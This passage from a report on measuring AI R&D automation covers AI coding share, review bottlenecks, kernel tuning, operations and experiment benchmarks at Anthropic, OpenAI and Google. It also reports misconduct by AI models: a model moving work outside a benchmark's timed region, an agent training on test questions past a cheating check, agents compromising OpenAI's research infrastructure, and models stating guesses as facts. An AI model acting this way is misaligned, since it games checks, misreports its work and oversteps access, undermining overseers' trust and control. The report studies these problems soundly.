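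| What it leaves open | Whether the ratings are right, and which tasks moved | Whether the output was worth having |

Even the companies' counts of agents at work, the simplest figure both could give, don't match. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If they all ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day by OpenAI's arithmetic, or 18 per person for a hypothetical research staff of 5,000. That is nearly six times OpenAI's ratio. This difference means very little until the companies publish their definitions. Anthropic may well use more agents, but the companies may also differ in what they count as an agent, or in whether they count an agent that is waiting for a result as working.

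### Measures that would say more

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of measures before either company published its figures. They argue that existing data comes mostly from benchmarks, which concentrate on software engineering and may not reflect what happens inside a company. They also want to track how automation affects safety research and human oversight. No single measure is reliable enough, so they recommend using several together. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

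The table below sets some of their measures beside the nearest figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Proposed measure | What it would help to find out | Nearest figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still occupies people | OpenAI's sorting of agents' output, with no matching record of people's hours |
| Capital's share of research spending | How far spending shifts from people to machines | OpenAI's agent use per researcher, without salaries to compare it with |
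| Division of compute | Whether safety research keeps up | Anthropic's estimate that safety got about 6% of research compute in one week of July |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI shapes decisions that people formally make | OpenAI's statement that people decide |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often AI's mistakes get past the people checking them | Anthropic's count of agent actions its live monitor blocked, about one in 47,000 |

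Data on how researchers spend their time would probably add the most to the automation index. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. For example, a team might spend 40% of its week writing code and 5% checking it. If agents took over most of the writing, the team might then spend 10% on writing and 25% on checking. The index might record that coding has moved to level 4, but time records would show that the team saved 10% of its week overall, not the 30% it saved on writing code.

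Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount, the division of compute and capital's share relatively easy for a company to track. Time records take somewhat more effort. Among the measures of oversight, reviews of past oversight take the most effort, because someone has to look for errors that nobody caught the first time. Outsiders could estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources. For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals published.

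Globaia reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its assessment of the company. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A company might object to publishing its automation level for each kind of task for the same reason, because competitors could use the list to decide which parts of their own research to automate next.

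## How much of the coding has been handed over?

AI has taken over more of the coding than of most other research work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Their engineers increasingly decide what the code should do and check the result, but checking has sped up much less than writing.

### Why coding went first

Programmers leave behind unusually good training examples because they keep the history of their work. They record a set of related changes as a "commit" and open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the program. The history of a large public project therefore contains thousands of solved problems, many with a description of the bug, the code before the repair, the repair, and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

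A company can turn the record of a code repair and its test into a reinforcement learning environment by hiding the repair and asking a model to write its own. The test serves as the verifier and often finishes within minutes. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, works the same way. Anthropic says that in two years, models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench problems to scoring about as high as the benchmark allows. Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, since a team can go back to an earlier commit, but it can't recover three months spent on the wrong research project.

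### What the percentages count

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated.

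The figures for Google and OpenAI are looser. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* cites a blog post in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at 75%. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the share at his company was roughly 80%, and that it was hard to know what share AI does not write. A company can count lines or whole changes, and can include or leave out code that a person later rewrote, so a five-point gap between two companies means very little.

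A high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence that engineers are working faster. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The summary published with their dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the resulting increase in output at only 3.6%. The gap arises because an engineer who lets a model write what she would have written anyway raises AI's share without finishing much sooner. This still applies, although the tools have improved since the researchers collected their data.

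Anthropic therefore also reports the volume of code merged, which for its typical engineer was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. Together, the two figures suggest that the 80% is conservative. If Claude wrote only 80% of the code, engineers would be writing the remaining fifth by hand, and that fifth alone is 1.6 times everything they merged per day in 2024. Engineers who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing that much more themselves.

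Some of the additional code would not exist without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's work.

### How often the code works

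Anthropic also measures how often its engineers' sessions with Claude Code succeed. A separate Claude reads each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term, which is also a problem with OpenAI's success rates.

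The result depends heavily on the definition of success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by Claude Code users in general, counts a session as a "verified success" only if there is also hard evidence, such as a passing test or a commit that matched the request. Among users who knew at least a moderate amount about the task, 28 to 33% of sessions were verified successes, while 91 to 92% were at least partly successful. These users and tasks differ from Anthropic's own, and a session can go well without leaving such evidence. The 76% may be accurate, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of the hardest sessions ended with code proven to work.

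Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can understand Claude's code and build on it, which is harder to measure. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though not all agreed.

### Why review becomes the slow step

Before a team merges a change, another engineer traditionally reads it, partly to catch errors and partly so that more than one person knows the code. If each engineer spends one day a week on review and everyone starts merging eight times as much code, reviewing at the same pace would take each of them eight days a week. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law.

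Anthropic has responded with an automated reviewer, a version of Claude that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The company tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That would have been an improvement, since the checks Anthropic had at the time missed all of these bugs. However, Anthropic doesn't give a number for false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

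The result may also not carry over to code that Claude writes. Anthropic describes the test as Claude catching mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had missed. When one copy of Claude reviews code written by another, both may share a misunderstanding, and then the reviewer will approve the mistake.

People are also reading less of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with fewer human review comments per line. The drop in comments could partly reflect cleaner code, so it doesn't prove that reviewers are careless.

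They propose testing whether people still understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. A few audits are enough if the problem is widespread. If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

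### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year.

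The researchers could not assign AI tools at random, so they measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a 25% increase.

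The company came close to its target after ten months and passed it by some measures, but AI does not explain all of the increase. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and rose further with more use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had made developers 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14 to 18%, and one of these estimates was not statistically significant.

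| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, yet output per developer had only doubled. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests tripled. The number of reviewers grew by half, which left each with twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

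AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports instead that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones. One explanation is that agents often get smaller, better-defined jobs, a difference that He and colleagues partly removed by comparing changes of equal size. Another is lack of scrutiny. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people and AI wrote together closed without explicit review.

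The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss damage that appears more slowly. The setting was favourable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

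### From more code to more software

A merged change is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most public software projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A developer from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many people who appear not to use AI use it privately.

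The study separates three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. The second is agents that work alongside the developer, and the third is agents that take a task and work on it alone. The figures below compare the estimated output of a developer who has adopted all three with that of one who has adopted none.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
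| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives at a stage and the human effort that stage requires. The elasticity is a number for how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. In a simple case where both inputs have equal weight, output *Y* depends on incoming code *A* and human effort *H* as follows:

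Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Output can rise further only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

The study also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be low quality, or users may not have found them yet.

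These results don't apply directly to a frontier laboratory. The study doesn't cover internal software, and much of a laboratory's code is written to run an experiment once, so nobody needs to release it or find customers for it. But the laboratory still has to review the code and fit it into a shared system, and the same shortage of human effort can appear at those stages.

### METR's trials

METR's best-known result on coding is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

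METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. In a later summary, METR (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially,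 though it can't say by how much.

Other methods give higher numbers but have their own weaknesses. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value. From the records of seven of its staff, METR (2026) also estimated that tasks done with Claude Code went 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time.

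Together, the studies support a moderate gain for ordinary software development, probably well below a doubling for many developers in early 2026. The gain could be larger with newer models and in laboratories that use agents more heavily, but none of these studies measured output inside a frontier laboratory.

### What remains hard

Agents still have trouble with requirements that nobody has written down. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of those that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge. That estimate adjusts for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human changes that the projects had once accepted. Some AI changes didn't fix the bug, some broke other code, and some ignored the project's standards.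 The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to check one particular solution, so it may fail a different solution that works equally well. In both cases the test captured only some of the real requirement, part of which was in a conversation between people.

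Large, old systems are another difficulty. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Finding a fault in a large system can be easier for an agent than extending the system safely. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. Claude could check whether the jobs still crashed, but an agent that adds a feature may get no such signal when it breaks an assumption that only a few engineers remember.

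There is little evidence about maintaining AI-written code over the long term because the tools are so new. One study found that the coding tool Cursor left open-source projects with lasting increases in complexity. A controlled experiment found no disadvantage when other developers later extended code written with AI. If engineers stop reading the code, problems may appear only when something fails and nobody on the team knows how the code works.

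People also still decide most of what to build. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. People have to decide what to build more often now that code takes less effort to produce. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long, although the project hardly needs it. Anthropic's employees now produce far more new tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones to drop.

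## Can AI systems do the systems engineering?

Systems engineering makes a correct training program run fast and without interruption on thousands of chips. Part of this work is performance tuning, which means speeding up training code and writing the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out each calculation. The rest is operations, which consists of keeping the processors working together, watching runs and recovering from failures. AI systems are already very good at tuning, where each attempt can be scored by timing the code. In operations, they quickly find the causes of many faults, but there is almost no public information about how well they perform on the largest runs.

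### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives every new model the same tuning problem. The model receives a program that trains a small language model, and it has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The program runs on ordinary processors, not the specialised chips used in real training runs, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's abilities and risks).

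| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9 times |

An expert's reference solution ran four times as fast as the starting code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach that speedup.

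As Anthropic points out, the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it is not the factor by which Claude could speed up Anthropic's own training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker because it covers only the first working day and doesn't show how far an expert would get in a week.

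A second test measures how much a model can speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Anthropic estimates that a person would make the kernel 4 times as fast in one hour, 200 times in eight hours and 300 times in forty, so human progress slows after the first eight hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190 times at best with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427 times. Anthropic later reported 399 times for Mythos Preview with the standard scaffold, so in this case changing the scaffold helped at least as much as using a newer model.

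These tests no longer help distinguish new models from experts. Recent models had exceeded the highest human baselines on many of them, so Anthropic didn't run them for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. METR did test that model on a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and it did markedly better than two other recent Claude models. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for such tasks, in which case the result is weaker evidence of their ability at tuning in general.

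### How a clock can mislead

Timing a program is an imperfect way to verify that it has become faster. In the training-code test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the relevant computation there, which left the timed part with almost nothing to do. Anthropic excluded such trials from the scores, and people checked every trial with a top score by hand. Because of these checks, the 51.9 figure should be free of this trick.

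Random variation in the timings causes a less obvious problem. After one optimisation job at Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. The code typically took about 7.58 microseconds. The model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although that was only 1.4% faster and about two standard deviations from normal. If the timings follow a bell curve, roughly one run in 44 is that fast by chance, so 160 runs should produce three or four. Adopting the supposedly faster version would bring no gain. Timing the old and new code many more times each would easily expose the mistake, but someone has to build that step into the test.

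### Tuned code in production

Google has used code tuned by AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent from Google DeepMind, in its own systems for more than two years. Google Cloud describes the method as a loop in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the versions to combine and change next.

One result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another is a 23% faster kernel for Gemini, Google's family of language models, whose training time fell by 1%.

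The second result shows how little one fast part can contribute. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

With *s* = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, *f* is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. An agent that wants a large overall gain has to speed up many parts. Google's engineers had probably tuned most of them already, which is also the most likely reason the gains look so small beside Anthropic's 52-fold speedup. The gains are still worth having, because 1% of a run that uses $100 million of computing power is $1 million, and later runs can benefit too.

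Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the agent to help design its TPUs, the specialised chips on which it trains models. Google has built one counterintuitive circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed into the next generation of these chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, whereas earlier efforts had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

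Google selected these successes, and it sells access to AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind doesn't report how often the agent found nothing useful, or how much time engineers spent writing the evaluators. But a circuit that a company puts into its chips is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because a mistake in the circuit would be expensive.

### Why results on chip code disagree

Research on kernels outside the large companies gives mixed results, mostly because the studies compare AI-written code with different baselines. In *Kernel Forge*, Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) made 14 kernels faster than they run in the "eager mode" of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The examples they give are 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast. Eager mode is fairly easy to beat because it runs operations one at a time without first optimising the whole program.

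In *KernelArc* (2026), Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues used a harder comparison, the public SOL-ExecBench leaderboard. Their system runs several agents in parallel, each with its own strategy, and lets them share conclusions through a common memory. On 20 August 2026 it ranked first on every task the researchers had tried. These were only some of the benchmark's tasks, picked to represent its categories.

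The least favorable results come from *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), which tested six frontier coding agents on writing kernels for 30 operations taken from records of a cluster that was serving models to users. The best agent reached about 10% of the "roofline", the highest speed that a chip's arithmetic and memory allow. Human-written code usually falls short of the roofline too, so this does not mean that people would do ten times better.

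Most of the agents' gap in speed came from operations that require specialised knowledge of the field, not from weak coding. In a case study, an agent given a library of expert advice and reference kernels wrote code that matched or beat code that engineers had tuned by hand. A company with good internal notes could therefore get much more from the same model than a general benchmark suggests.

Models can make mistakes when they don't look such knowledge up. An Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on how optimisations for one kind of chip carry over to another. The model had read the kernel's source code but hadn't checked which solution the production models used, and the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant to them. It also invented a function that doesn't exist. Anthropic notes that the model could find the right answers once the user asked, but hadn't verified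 its claims before writing them down.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The best-documented case of an agent doing operations work comes from Anthropic, where Claude found out why training jobs were crashing in about two hours. The engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tried one setting after another and, according to Anthropic, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging option, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix.

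The incident was easier to investigate because a crash is unmistakable, tens of thousands of jobs were failing in the same way, and a test on one of them took few resources. Claude could therefore be wrong many times without much harm. Anthropic also chose the example to show what its model can do, so it doesn't tell us how often such investigations succeed.

A more systematic test is CoBench, which Anthropic built from problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a date before the solution, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful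 for this kind of work. One possible reason for the lower score is that it tended to end its investigations too early.

CoBench is probably closer to daily work than the tuning tests, because the model has to decide which of many records matter. But the model works only from a snapshot, so it can't try a repair on the live cluster, which was the decisive step in the crash investigation.

At OpenAI, the fall in questions to colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that agents have taken over some troubleshooting. Researchers asked fewer questions even though they ran more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, the company's chart counts only posts that start a new conversation in one channel. If agents now answer the easy questions, the remaining ones may take colleagues longer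 to answer, and support teams may have saved less time than the chart suggests.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents much more to monitor runs. It is harder to tell how well the agents do this, because even a high success rate means little if most runs are healthy. If 5 runs in 100 develop a fault, an agent that always reports "all is well" would be right 95% of the time without catching a single fault. OpenAI hasn't published how many real faults its agents caught or how many false alarms they raised, both of which are needed to judge a monitor.

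### The largest runs

None of this evidence is specifically about the runs that produce frontier models. Anthropic's incident involved many separate jobs, and OpenAI's figures combine tasks of all sizes. The 2022 account of OPT-175B, whose training was monitored by people, is still among the more detailed public accounts of a large run. Companies have a commercial reason to keep newer accounts private. Any judgement about agents on the largest runs must therefore rest mainly on how those runs differ from ordinary jobs.

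Some faults hardly ever appear in a small test. A fault that occurs once in a million hours of chip time would appear, on average, about every 14 years on a test machine with 8 chips, but every 20 hours on a cluster of 50,000. An agent can't reproduce such a fault on a few spare machines, and the records of the large run may contain only a handful of examples, each hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time.

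Testing on the full cluster is possible but expensive. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those 50,000 chips cost $150,000 an hour. Testing twenty guesses for an hour each would cost $3 million, so the method that worked in the crash investigation would be hard to justify. In an assessment included in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card, METR found the model especially strong where objective feedback is plentiful. METR tentatively thinks that much real AI research has sparser and more expensive feedback than the usual tests, and depends more on foresight.

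Other faults produce no error message. A damaged batch of data or a chip that occasionally miscalculates may only slow the model's learning slightly. The error curve still falls, and nobody has an identical healthy run to compare it with. An agent has to notice that something is slightly off, which takes more suspicion than Mythos Preview showed in the tutorial session. It reported a training run as complete because it had mistaken the target amount of training for the amount already done. The user doubted the report, and the agent had missed that the model's error was too high for a finished run. Anthropic says it drew such examples from several versions of Mythos Preview during development. Its card for Mythos 5.1 still lists stating guesses as facts when they could easily be checked among the main weaknesses.

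People also still do the physical repairs. An agent can detect a failing machine, move its work to a spare and request a replacement part, but a technician has to fit it. With enough spares, a slow repair reduces the company's capacity somewhat without stopping the run.

Stopping a run is different, because an agent could do it with a single command. Suppose an investigation would idle the 50,000 chips for six hours, at a cost of $900,000, and an undetected fault would waste $20 million of further training. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 4.5%. The hard part is estimating whether that chance is nearer 2% or 10%, and a model that presents guesses as facts is a poor source for that estimate.

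A company also has to consider what else an agent could do with the access it needs. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that provides the closed-off workspaces where agents run during training. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and training activity fell sharply while teams adapted. Anthropic sees fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 than from earlier models, partly because it has tightened its controls on tools that can do damage. The remaining cases mostly involve the model destroying its own work. For a small job, such an accident wastes an afternoon, and a company can reasonably let an agent restart the job alone. For a run that has been going for two months, it makes sense to keep an engineer on call, even if an agent does nearly all of the monitoring.

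## Can AI systems run experiments when the goal is fixed?

In much of AI research, a researcher proposes a change to a model or program, tests it, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. Once someone has chosen the goal and the score, AI agents can run this loop for hours without help. The best agents of 2026 beat expert solutions to some narrow problems, but they were far behind professional teams at post-training a model, and some raised the score without making the improvement it was meant to measure.

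### One run of the loop

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100, a specialised Nvidia chip, to make Google's small Gemma-3-4B model better at writing short Python programs. Gemma had only been pre-trained, and it solved none of the 20 problems in Claude's first check.

The agent found training examples online, wrote a training program and started a run on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete and the progress display showed an estimated nine hours remaining. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, found a missing file and measured a score of 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's use of Opus 4.5 cost $4.62. The agent handled the errors in its code well, but an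 engineer would probably have seen within minutes that the first run couldn't finish in time.

The scores in such a loop are noisy. The agent measured the last two on 150 problems, which gives each a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so part of the rise from 28.7% to 37.3% may be luck. Trying many versions and keeping the best makes this worse, as it did with Mythos Preview's repeated timings. A larger test would reduce the error but leave time for fewer attempts.

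Researchers turn the loop into a benchmark by fixing everything except the agent's choices. They supply a starting program or model, a computer, a time limit and a scoring program, and usually a human solution for comparison.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in total. Agents scored higher when time was short, but people gained more from additional hours and scored higher when given more time.

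The agents of 2024 are long out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes better results than the company's earlier models achieved, especially in speeding up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and in an experiment on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the human reference solution scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

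Both models scored below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning that models may soon accelerate or automate AI research to a risky degree. The company evidently doesn't think that beating the reference solutions on average is enough to warrant that warning. A model can also average well despite weaknesses, because a very high score on one task makes up for a low score on another.

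### Post-training a small model

The Gemma run is one of 28 combinations in PostTrainBench, which pairs four small base models with seven benchmarks. A base model has only been through pre-training. These four have at most about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Agents could search the web and choose their own data and training method, but they could not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

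The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap.

Some of that gain required little research. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. The agents probably achieved much of their gain by training the models to present their answers correctly.

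| Benchmark | Base model | After post-training by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Doctoral-level science questions | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Short Python programs | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
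| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |

The largest gain was in function calling, where the model has to write a request to another program in exactly the right form. A few hours of training on examples can teach this. On the multiple-choice science questions, the agent's result was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The models hardly improved at competition mathematics, even though a program can check the answers, which lets the agent measure progress but doesn't give it a training method that works.

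Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. In the clearest one, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google had built a general-purpose model, while the agent only had to improve its score on one benchmark. The same agent also repeatedly trained on this benchmark's test questions when working with three of the four base models. Runs that the cheating check caught received the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed. But the check relied on a language model and may have missed some cases.

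Developers usually use thousands of chip-hours for post-training, so ten hours on one chip put the agents at a disadvantage. More time might not have helped much, though, because many agents stopped after two or three hours. When the researchers allowed twenty hours, agents often finished in under ten.

Agents also rarely tried other training methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers, and adjusted the data and settings through as many as ten versions of the script. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, but that they will need more advanced methods to approach the official versions. Progress toward 30% was fast. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in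 September 2025, scored 9.9%, and about half a year later an agent using Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that.

### Thirty-six tasks in four families

*Autolab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with a benchmark of 36 tasks that researchers and engineers had faced in their own jobs. Each task begins with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it.

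For tasks about speed, the score *s* depends on the starting time *B*, the time of a human reference solution *R*, and the agent's time *m*:

s = ½ × log(B/m) / log(B/R)

The scoring program limits each score to between 0 and 1. An agent that changes nothing gets 0, and one that matches the human solution gets 0.5. One task is to speed up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the human solution takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds in 44 rounds of changes over about 40 minutes, for a score of roughly 0.93. Each halving of the time adds about 0.17 to the score.

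Tasks about quality, such as lowering a model's error, use a simpler scale where matching the human solution earns 1. So a score of 0.5 can mean the agent did as well as the expert or only half as well, depending on the task.

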